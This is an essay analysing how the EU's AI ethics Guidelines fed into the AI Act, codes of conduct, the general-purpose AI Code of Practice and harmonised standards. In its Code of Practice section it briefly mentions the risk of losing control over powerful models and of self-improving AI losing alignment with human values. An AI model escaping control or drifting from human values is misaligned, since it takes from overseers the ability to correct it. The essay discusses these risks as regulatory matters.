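Developers respond more reliably to enforced rules than to principles, so much of the Guidelines' influence depends on what legislators did with them. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules in the AI Act. Legislators made some of the Guidelines' requirements compulsory for a limited group of systems, turned a few concerns into bans, and left the rest voluntary.

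### Ethics before and after the law

Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who had opposed Metzinger over long-term risks, calls ethics hard when it helps to make or change the law, and soft when it guides people who already comply with the law (*Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, 2018). One of his examples of hard ethics is the support for an Icelandic law that makes employers prove they pay women and men equally. A company that proved this before the law required it would have been practising soft ethics, although the value is the same.

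Floridi thinks soft ethics, which asks companies to obey the law and then do a little more, makes sense only where the law is morally decent. It would be a mistake in a country that disregards human rights. In 2021 he described self-regulation as a good step, to be followed by others, including legal ones.

The Guidelines began as soft ethics. Poe notes in *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?* that the expert group cited Floridi's approach and wrote that following ethical principles goes beyond legal compliance. The Guidelines became hard ethics, the kind that shapes law, when the Commission used them to draft the AI Act. They are still soft ethics for everything the Act leaves out.

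The legal scholar Mariachiara Tallacchini is more suspicious of the EU's use of ethics. *From commitment to committees*, Tallacchini's 2009 paper, which is mainly about biotechnology, describes EU ethics as a soft legal tool for getting new technology accepted. In 1991 the Commission considered assessing the social benefits of biotechnology as well as its safety, quality and efficacy. It decided against this, mainly because the uncertainty might drive investment away, and later that year a group of ethics advisers began work instead. Many directives have since made ethics a formal step in a legal procedure, which gives this soft tool binding effects. Tallacchini objects that experts' opinions then stand in for the values of citizens, who never get to express their own.

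Much of this also applies to the Guidelines, since the Commission again wanted European industry to compete and again asked appointed experts to set out shared values. The comparison is weaker after 2019, because elected members of Parliament debated which of those values should bind companies and voted on hundreds of amendments.

### How a voluntary text gains legal effect

In *Recital 7* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, EU legislators wrote that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the voluntary Guidelines into account. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it traced its requirements for these systems to the Guidelines and noted that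 more than 350 organisations had tried the Guidelines out. These direct references are better evidence of influence than the similar headings, since almost any law on dangerous products would require safety and documentation.

Ethics guidelines can also help judges interpret the law. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which legislators explain their reasons, and they are not legally binding. The GDPR has 99 articles and 173 recitals. Floridi explains that the Court of Justice uses the recitals to interpret grey areas in the articles, and that ethical principles can help people interpret the recitals.

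The AI Act has similar gaps. Under Article 14, for example, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. If a welfare office gives one clerk hundreds of flags a day, a court might have to decide whether that is effective oversight. It could look at recital 27, in which legislators endorse the Guidelines and mention human dignity and appropriate human control. This gives the Guidelines more weight than they had as the work of an advisory group. But the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions, so a recital helps most when a provision has several plausible meanings.

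Companies can also write the Guidelines' values into voluntary codes. Standards bodies can write the values into harmonised standards, and companies that follow those standards are presumed compliant.

Poe worried that these different uses would leave companies unsure what compliance means. In 2020 Parliament had called for European certificates of ethical compliance, which suggested that companies might need an ethical assessment as well as a legal one. Legislators largely removed this worry in the final Act by calling the group's principles non-binding. Poe also asked which fundamental rights a company should protect beyond what the law requires, when the law already balances those rights against each other. This is still a problem for companies that follow the Guidelines voluntarily. For example, a bank that collects less data than the law allows protects privacy better but may be unable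 to test its model for bias.

Mesarcik, Podrouzek and Gavornik, in *On defense of “ethification” of law*, see a benefit in bringing ethics into compliance work, such as the impact assessments companies carry out under the GDPR. That seems plausible, since a company can only assess harms that someone has thought of.

### What recital 27 keeps and leaves out

Legislators refer to the Guidelines at most length in *Recital 27* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), where they call the group's seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles". The recital does not list the four principles from which the group derived these requirements, so readers do not learn how the group justified the requirements.

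Some of the definitions are also narrower than the group's. Privacy and data governance means following "privacy and data protection rules" and using data of high quality and integrity. Fairness includes avoiding unfair biases "that are prohibited by Union or national law", whereas the group wanted developers to avoid unfair bias even where it was legal. Suppose a lender's model works badly for people who have recently changed jobs. Discrimination law generally doesn't protect them, so this part of the recital gives the lender no reason to fix the model. Floridi's soft ethics covers what should be done beyond legal compliance, so a principle that requires only compliance excludes it.

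Other definitions require more than compliance. For example, AI should respect human dignity and personal autonomy and benefit all human beings. Legislators did not mention the other sentient beings that the group had counted as stakeholders.

They also left accountability undefined, although they listed it among the seven. This matters because the group put its instructions on trade-offs under accountability. A developer who knows the Guidelines only from the recital would not learn that organisations should document their trade-offs and answer for them.

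The recital ends with mostly mild instructions. The design and use of AI models should reflect the principles "when possible", and the recital encourages companies, researchers, civil society and standards bodies to consider them "as appropriate". The wording is firmer for codes of conduct, for which the principles should "in any case" serve as a basis.

### The general principles that Parliament wanted

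Most of these definitions come almost word for word from an article that Parliament wanted in the binding part of the Act. Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, included a new Article 4a, which would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles for all AI systems. Accountability was not among these either, which probably explains why the recital does not define it.

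Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the national governments dropped the article before they agreed on the Act in December 2023. This had a limited effect. Companies with high-risk systems would have followed the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements, which they have to do anyway. For other systems, such as spam filters, Parliament specified that companies could apply the principles through standards, codes and a few other provisions "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". An authority would therefore have struggled to fine these companies for ignoring the principles.

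Moving the principles from an article to a recital weakened them in two ways. A court can rely on a recital with less confidence than on an article. Parliament had also wanted to require the Commission to include the principles in its requests for standards, and to require standards bodies to treat them as objectives. The recital only encourages those bodies to take the principles into account. Losing these requirements probably matters more, because engineers are more likely to work from a standard than from a promise of best efforts.

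### From requirements to articles

The binding part of the Act contains more specific duties, most of them for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main provisions in the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (human oversight) | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 (risk management), Article 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Binding for high-risk systems |
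| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (quality of data) | Binding for high-risk systems; the GDPR protects personal data in all systems |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 (records, information for deployers), Article 50 (telling people about AI), Article 86 (explaining decisions) | Mostly for high-risk systems; Article 50 also covers others, such as chatbots |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (checking data for bias), Article 16 (accessibility), Article 95 (inclusive design) | Bias checks and accessibility binding for high-risk systems; inclusive design voluntary |
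| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95 (codes of conduct) | Mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Article 11 (documentation), Article 17 (quality management), Article 85 (complaints) | Documentation and quality management binding for high-risk systems; complaints possible about any breach of the Act |

Legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, a bank will have to meet them for a credit-scoring system, while the provider of a spam filter will not. The provider must still obey the GDPR, but the AI Act does not require it to test the filter's accuracy or let a person overrule its decisions.

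The Act is clearer than the group's checklist about who can get an explanation. The checklist mentioned only users, while Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision. If a bank relies on a high-risk system to refuse a woman a mortgage, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Of the guidelines' values, environmental well-being was cut back the most during negotiations over the AI Act. Parliament wanted the rules for high-risk systems to address risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the final version of Article 9 requires providers to manage only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, generally have to document how much energy their models consume,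 but the Act does not require them to use less. A hospital's diagnostic system must therefore meet binding rules on accuracy, but only voluntary codes cover its electricity use.

### Red lines and prohibited practices

Some of the red lines that the expert group gave up in 2018 returned in Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list originally had eight practices, and legislators added two in 2026 that cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains.

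The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* said that governments should never score citizens systematically. Under Article 5, scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. For example, a city may not refuse a family a flat because the parents scored badly for returning library books late. A government may still score people for a related purpose. But the ban also covers companies, because Parliament removed the Commission's proposed limit to public authorities. The condition about context partly answers Loi's objection that schools and lenders score people too, because it still allows a school to grade its pupils.

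Legislators disagreed more about facial recognition. Parliament wanted to ban all real-time identification of people in public places by their faces or other biometric data. The final ban covers only law enforcement, and it has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of serious crimes. The police normally need permission in advance from a court or an independent authority. They also have to consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and how using it would affect people's rights. The exceptions therefore bring back the proportionality test that a ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

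The Act does not ban covert AI or autonomous weapons, two of the draft's critical concerns. For AI systems that pass as human, Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. This is close to what the group demanded. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act because it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

Article 5 also prohibits practices that were not among the draft's critical concerns, though some of these prohibitions reflect the draft's principles. Under the final Guidelines, AI systems should not "unjustifiably" manipulate people. Legislators replaced "unjustifiably" with conditions. Manipulative or deceptive techniques are illegal if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant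 harm. A shopping app that tricks customers into spending ten euros too much would probably not meet the last condition, although consumer law might still forbid it. Developers can test a product against these conditions more easily than against the original wording, but somebody still has to decide what harm is significant.

The Act also partly settles the group's example of predictive policing. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Parliament had wanted a wider ban that also covered groups of people and predictions based on past offences or a person's location. The final text generally allows a map of streets with many burglaries but bans a list that ranks residents by personality alone. Lists that combine a profile with other evidence are the hardest cases, because the police and the courts have to decide whether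 that evidence is substantial enough to exempt the list from the ban.

### Codes of conduct for other systems

Legislators rely on codes of conduct under Article 95 for systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165*, providers should be encouraged to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements voluntarily, adapted to the lower risk. The codes can also cover elements of the Guidelines, environmental sustainability, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people.

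Article 95 lets a single company write its own code of conduct. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, companies may involve civil society organisations and academics but don't have to. The article has the same weakness as the group's checklist, because a company can choose its own commitments and judge whether it has met them.

Breaking a voluntary promise can be illegal. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect what they buy. For example, an email provider that promises to train its filter only on volunteers' mail could break consumer law by using everyone's. A promise to "respect privacy" would carry much less risk because it is hard to verify. The directive therefore encourages companies to keep their precise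 promises, but they can also reduce their legal risk by making vague ones.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is newer soft law that is more closely tied to binding rules. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 stakeholders. Since August 2025, those rules have required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and safety.

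A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets these duties, which reduces paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way, and the Commission has indicated that it may be stricter with such companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, though it still has to comply with the Act.

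SpringLex, an online edition of the Act, lists recital 27 as relevant to codes of practice, but the Code covers only some of the Guidelines' values. Its three chapters are on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and none is devoted to fairness or environmental well-being. The Code does require providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control over them. The expert group's 2018 draft had raised a similar risk, that self-improving AI might lose its alignment with human values, but the group's members disagreed about how large a concern such long-term risks were.

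The companies also have to assess whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or harmfully manipulate people. For each risk, a company sets its own measurable criteria in advance for how much is acceptable, based on what the model can do. It should release the model only if all the risks are acceptable, and it cannot quietly relax its criteria when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

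Suppose that 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without AI. One company decides that its model must not raise this above 15%, and another sets the limit at 30%. If each builds a model that raises it to 20%, the first has to add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second can release an equally dangerous one. Real criteria are more complicated, and both companies would have to justify theirs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Guidelines, organisations did not have to send their assessments to anyone.

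The Code also requires outside experts to evaluate the models. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is as safe as one already known to comply, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as this helps people assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how much risk a company has accepted on their behalf.

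## Trade-offs for legislators and standard-setters

Under the Code of Practice, a company decides how much risk the public should bear and then defends its decision to the AI Office. Legislators could have made more of these decisions themselves. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AI Act leaves too many of them to private companies. The argument starts from "normative ambiguity", which means that people who agree a law should protect dignity, privacy or equality still disagree about what each of these requires. Anyone who turns such a value into a rule has to choose one meaning, even when the work looks technical.

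### Graded risks or equal rights

Legislators can grade rules by risk, so that a credit-scoring system faces strict duties and a spam filter almost none, or they can give people the same rights against every system. Grading lets an authority concentrate on the worst dangers. Suppose it can inspect 100 systems a year, and that one in five high-risk systems breaks the rules and harms 1,000 people, while one in fifty low-risk systems breaks them and harms 100. Inspecting only high-risk systems would uncover about 20 violations that harm 20,000 people in total, compared with about 2 that harm 200 if it inspected only low-risk ones.

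But if the country has 5,000 low-risk systems, they harm 10,000 people in total. Orwat and colleagues object that these people have the same fundamental rights as everyone else. They argue that legislators who grade the rules by risk accept some violations of rights in return for innovation and lower costs.

The EU chose to grade its rules by risk. Orwat and colleagues report that the Commission rejected rules that apply regardless of risk because of the burden on companies and the administrative costs, although it considered them a more effective way to enforce existing law on fundamental rights.

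Legislators can give everyone the same rights and still focus enforcement on risk, because an authority can inspect the riskiest systems first. Data protection authorities can already do this under the GDPR, which covers spam filters as well as credit scores. Companies would still have to pay for compliance. A two-person firm that makes a spam filter could hardly afford the paperwork required of a medical device manufacturer, which is a reason to give it light duties but not to exempt it.

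Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* makes a different criticism of risk regulation, that it encourages people to improve a system instead of asking whether anyone should use it. A welfare office required to manage the risks of its fraud model will look for a better model, while claimants may think that no model should judge them. The prohibitions in Article 5 address this criticism for only a few practices.

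Grading systems by risk also requires a threshold for high risk. The more broadly legislators define it, the more harmless systems they burden and the fewer dangerous ones they miss. Orwat and colleagues note that Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers judge for themselves whether a system in a listed area poses a significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the Act since 27 July 2026 and narrows one part of the definition. Under it, AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance has no safety function, so it counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or property. Providers who decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk must still register it, but with less information than before.

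### One law for every sector

A single law for all sectors leaves fewer gaps, and a developer who sells the same software to banks and hospitals has to learn only one set of rules. But a value can mean different things in different settings. Orwat and colleagues give the example of equality, which has come to mean mainly equal opportunity in schools and workplaces, but means equal political status in democratic processes. Even within medicine, a hospital manager may need to compare how a system treats groups of patients, while a doctor has to decide what is fair to an individual patient.

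The EU chose one broadly worded law that standards could adapt to particular sectors, though Orwat and colleagues were unsure whether standards bodies would do this. In the Omnibus, legislators moved partly back towards separate rules. For example, both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law would have applied in full to a factory robot with an AI camera that stops its arm when a worker comes near. Now mainly the machinery law will apply, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it that protect workers to a level consistent with the AI Act. Those requirements must apply by August 2028.

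For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties in the AI Act can be limited because the product's own law protects people at least as well. Manufacturers will have fewer overlapping duties, but the Commission will have to judge when two laws give equal protection, which is easier for injuries than for rights. For example, a law written mainly to prevent physical injuries may do little to protect patients from a diagnostic system that works worse for one ethnic group.

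### Numbers or judgement

A rule with a numerical limit is easier to follow and enforce. If the law allowed a gap of at most 3 percentage points between men's and women's false positive rates, developers could test for it, buyers could compare products, and an authority could prove a violation.

Orwat and colleagues acknowledge such advantages but have many objections. A number looks objective, which hides the value judgement behind it. Each fairness metric is based on its own idea of justice, so a legislator who picks one settles a political dispute, perhaps without noticing. Developers may also neglect whatever the number does not measure, such as how caseworkers use a score. Most privacy metrics measure how well a system keeps people anonymous or their data confidential, but the right to privacy also protects people against feeling they must withhold their opinions because they do not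 know who is watching. One limit also rarely suits every use, since criminal courts worry most about false positives and doctors about false negatives.

Some people object to being judged by statistics, however good the statistics are. Orwat and colleagues cite a ruling on automated credit decisions by Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which emphasised that figures about other people are an inadequate basis for assessing one person's creditworthiness.

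But if a law relied only on judgement, officials deciding case by case could treat similar people differently without anyone noticing. Statistics may be a poor way to decide whether a system is fair, but they are hard to replace as evidence. Amsterdam, for example, discovered its model's bias against women only from the aggregate results.

Orwat and colleagues worry that grading violations from trivial to serious implies that people can lose part of a right. This objection is weaker than the others, because courts that apply the proportionality test grade interferences in much this way, and people still have their rights.

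The EU requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets the providers choose those metrics and thresholds.

### How much risk to a right is acceptable

Authorities can base limits on workplace chemicals partly on evidence of how much of a substance makes people ill. Orwat and colleagues point out that no such evidence can set limits for risks to rights. Research can show why a hiring system discriminates, but not how much discrimination a society should accept. A strict limit protects more people but keeps some useful systems off the market, while a loose one can allow harm to many people because a single AI system can make so many decisions. For example, a 1% rate of wrongful rejections among 2 million job applicants would affect 20,000 people.

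EU legislators banned some practices and accepted some risk from everything else. The provider of a high-risk system judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tells the deployer about it. According to Orwat and colleagues, the deployer may misunderstand or ignore this information and unknowingly pass the risk on to people who never agreed to it. If one of them sues for discrimination, the deployer may have to answer for a risk the provider considered acceptable. Orwat and colleagues think legislators missed a chance to set limits centrally, which would also have given companies more legal certainty.

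Even a ban can allow some risk. The ban that legislators added in 2026 prohibits providers from selling AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. A general image generator remains legal if its provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures against such misuse. Under recital 12, measures can be adequate if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Legislators could hardly have demanded certainty, since no filter catches everything.

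Orwat and colleagues are stricter about rights that rest on human dignity. They argue that tolerating errors in software that predicts reoffending can mean tolerating false imprisonment. This argument goes too far, because judges without software also imprison innocent people, and a rule against any such risk would close the courts. It is more useful to compare a system's errors with those of whatever it replaces.

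Their better argument is about who weighs rights against other interests. When a court assesses a limit on someone's right, it looks for a public interest that justifies the limit, whereas a provider weighs other people's rights against its own profits. Parliament cannot set an error rate for every product, but it could limit error rates for a few uses that people cannot avoid, such as fraud checks on welfare claims.

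### Flexible or predictable law

A precise law lets companies plan, but it can quickly go out of date. Larsson points out that AI changes faster than legislation, which is a reason to keep the wording open. For example, a company can calculate in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations for the most powerful models, but as training methods improve, an equally capable model may fall below it. The Commission can therefore also classify models by their capabilities, which is harder for companies to predict.

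*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts many uncertainties in enforcement and recommends that authorities, companies and affected people learn quickly from experience. That would make the law clearer over time, but the first companies and the first people affected would suffer the consequences of the mistakes.

Legislators also had to weigh flexibility against clear guidance in the Omnibus. The original Act provided for a binding template for the plans companies must make to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. Legislators replaced it with a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by September 2027, to give companies more flexibility while still showing them what a good plan looks like.

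The line between high-risk and other systems also depends on guidance. According to a June note by the law firm Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission had released draft guidelines on how to classify systems. Companies therefore need soft law to predict what the binding law requires of them.

### How standards fill the gaps

Harmonised standards will give much of the Act's open wording its practical meaning. The European Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law. If so, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

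That publication gives the standard its legal effect. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, if a high-risk system follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. Companies can ignore the standard, but then they have to interpret the law themselves and risk getting it wrong.

The EU has long used technical standards to regulate product safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that before the AI Act, the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU rules, had never certified respect for fundamental rights. A toy standard can set a minimum size for parts so that children don't choke on them. The AI Act, however, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and no measurement can show what level is appropriate for a system that advises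 on parole.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call such problems hard normative questions. Answering one means choosing an interpretation of a value such as equality, or deciding which trade-off between competing interests is acceptable. Whether AI should avoid killing people is not a hard question in this sense, because almost everyone agrees on the answer, but how much bias a provider may leave in its training data is much harder. *Standardised bias?* notes that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail on bias to the standards bodies.

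### Three ways to write a standard

Laux and colleagues describe three pathways for standards bodies. One is to answer the hard questions themselves, for example by setting a maximum gap between false positive rates. Developers would then know exactly what to do, but the right limit depends on what a system decides and about whom, so a single number would not suit every product. Standards bodies also lack a mandate from voters. To make up for this, Laux and colleagues think the bodies would at least have to consult widely, work openly and produce standards that serve everyone affected. They doubt that the bodies will try, and point out that the 52 members of the expert group could not agree on red lines.

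Another pathway is to follow any existing consensus in laws and treaties, which have more democratic authority than a technical committee. Laux and colleagues give an example from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. When ISO began work on social responsibility, its consumer policy committee wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group that included labour and environmental groups replied that ISO had no authority to set social obligations. The resulting standard, ISO 26000, contains only guidance.

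Even in drafting guidance, governments disagreed about the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty does not justify ignoring a serious threat, and about whether precautions had to be cost-effective. Some feared that the wording could affect international law, so officially independent delegates began to respond to their governments' positions. The final text mostly repeated principles that states had already accepted.

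ISO's work on AI has been similarly cautious. Its 2021 report on bias describes several fairness metrics but does not define fairness. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, allows certification, but it leaves organisations to define their own requirements for data quality, so a company could set weak requirements and still meet that clause.

The consensus therefore does not extend to the hard questions. Laux and colleagues warn that certificates would then give a false impression of safety and agreement, while providers chose the trade-offs themselves. If a system later treated people unfairly, the caseworker who used it could be blamed despite having had little influence on its design.

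Laux and colleagues recommend a third pathway, ethical disclosure by default. A standard would leave the acceptable trade-off open but require every provider to run, document and report a minimum set of tests. These could include bias tests under several definitions of fairness, explanations of the model, impact assessments, and records of the provider's ethical decisions. Organisations that use the system, people affected by it, civil society groups, courts and regulators could request the results. Local decision-makers would then choose which trade-offs to accept. Laux and colleagues compare this to EU equality law, where judges decide case by case but would benefit from consistent statistical evidence.

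Suppose a city wants to buy a tool that flags welfare claims for fraud. Under this proposal, the provider would have to report, by several measures, how often the tool wrongly flags people in each group. The elected council could then choose between the measures or refuse to buy the tool. Letting the council decide is more legitimate than leaving the choice to the provider's engineers, and it is workable if the council has someone who understands the figures.

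The proposal works less well when the local decision-maker is a bank. Much like the provider, the bank has an interest in cheap decisions, and a rejected applicant who sees the test results still cannot make the bank change the system. A city can also ignore the people affected, as Amsterdam did with its welfare recipients. Standards bodies would have to decide which tests to require. If the required tests left out disabled applicants, for example, discrimination against them could stay hidden. Choosing tests is still a smaller value judgement than setting one limit for everybody.

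Orwat and colleagues would probably object that two cities could then protect the same right to different degrees. They want elected legislators to make the major decisions because fundamental rights are universal, whereas Laux and colleagues want local decisions because the right answer depends on context. These positions are partly compatible, since legislators could set a minimum level of protection and let cities choose among the options above it, using the evidence that providers disclose. For banks and employers, a regulator or court would have to take the council's place.

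### Civil society's access to standard-setting

The Commission's request requires standards bodies to include enough expertise on fundamental rights. But when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined civil society's participation in JTC 21, most of the experts it drew on identified prohibitive barriers, including the time commitment, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which a patients' group with three employees can't do.

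JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, according to the Council of the EU. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, keeps outsiders informed about the committee's work, but it says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. People can more easily demand access to finished standards. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people usually have to buy. The ruling doesn't help those who want to change a standard while it is still a draft.

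Pressure to finish has also made access harder. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on AI standards if national members approved them in an earlier consultation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the consultation remains open to all stakeholders and the measure is temporary. But if the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version. A disability group could therefore point out a serious gap, and companies could still rely on the unchanged standard until then.

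The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, questioned the Commission about its review of AI standards and the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

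If better access brought many campaigners into JTC 21, they would notice more problems, but the committee's members would still be unelected. *From technology to democracy* argues that harmonised standards, like voluntary codes, are not inherently democratic and depend on safeguards for participation and accountability. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, similarly warns that the Act relies too heavily on private governance.

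### Where the standards stand

The standards are late. The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's timeline. A later request moved it to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

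This standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite for high-risk systems. Other parts were still drafts in 2026. CEN and CENELEC sent out the risk management draft for consultation in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft entered consultation the same month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027.

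Laux and colleagues predicted that standards would describe procedures instead of answering hard questions. EN 18286 fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, since a quality management standard would describe procedures in any case. The risk management standard will be a better test, because Article 9 requires someone to judge which remaining risks are acceptable.

### Sensitive data and discrimination

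Legislators did resolve one hard conflict themselves, between privacy and non-discrimination in tests for bias. These tests often need sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health, religion or political opinions, and the GDPR prohibits most uses of it. In Article 10(5) of the AI Act, legislators allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

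The exception did not cover a bank that bought a credit-scoring system, even though the bank could introduce bias through how it used the system. It also excluded systems outside the high-risk category. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. According to the National Law Review (2026), the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that uses under the exception should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, with robust safeguards. Their advice largely prevailed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note on the negotiations, lists strict necessity among the points in the agreed text.

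The final version, in a new Article 4a, extends the exception to everyone the Commission had proposed. An organisation may use sensitive data to look for bias if it meets all these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
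3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Organisations outside the high-risk rules, and deployers of high-risk systems, may look only for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

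Legislators did the final weighing in the proportionality test themselves. They declared in recital 9 that correcting bias is a substantial public interest, so a company does not have to decide whether fairness can ever justify using sensitive data, only whether its own use is necessary. By contrast, the expert group's Guidelines left both questions to the organisation.

How much data is strictly necessary still depends on a value judgement about how small an inequality is worth finding. Suppose a city's fraud tool wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in the majority and 15% in a minority. If the city tests it on 50 innocent people from the minority, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere between 5% and 25%, so the city might miss the gap. With 800 people, the measured rate would normally fall between 12.5% and 17.5%, which would make the gap clear. The city therefore needs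 about 800 people's ethnic data to find a gap of 5 points, and would need far more to find a gap of 1 point.

Two of the safeguards also make bias harder to find or prove. Outside auditors are not allowed to see the sensitive data, so they have to trust the organisation's figures, as the journalists who examined Amsterdam's model did. Deletion is a problem because a corrected model can turn out to be biased in the opposite direction once it is in use, as Amsterdam's did. An organisation that had already deleted its data would have to collect more to discover this, and show again that it needed the data.

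However, the exception lets far more organisations hold sensitive data, and hackers could steal it from any of them. Members of the minority bear that risk, but they benefit only if the organisation finds a bias and corrects it. Legislators also stated that the extended exception creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias once Article 10 applies, but a company with another kind of system can choose not to, and so avoid learning that it discriminates.

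Article 4a seems a reasonable compromise because it allows tests that privacy law might otherwise have prevented and protects the people whose data the tests use. But it would be fairer to those people if organisations also had to publish the results. The article does not prevent this, since an organisation can publish totals without giving anyone access to individual records.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

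The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Legislators explained in recital 40 that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities. They argued that applying the duties on time would have significantly increased costs, and they wanted to reduce the risk that countries would interpret the rules differently. Their argument has some merit, because a small company that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them when the standards appeared, while a large competitor could more easily have paid for both rounds of testing. Legislators also said that they were not reducing the level of protection.

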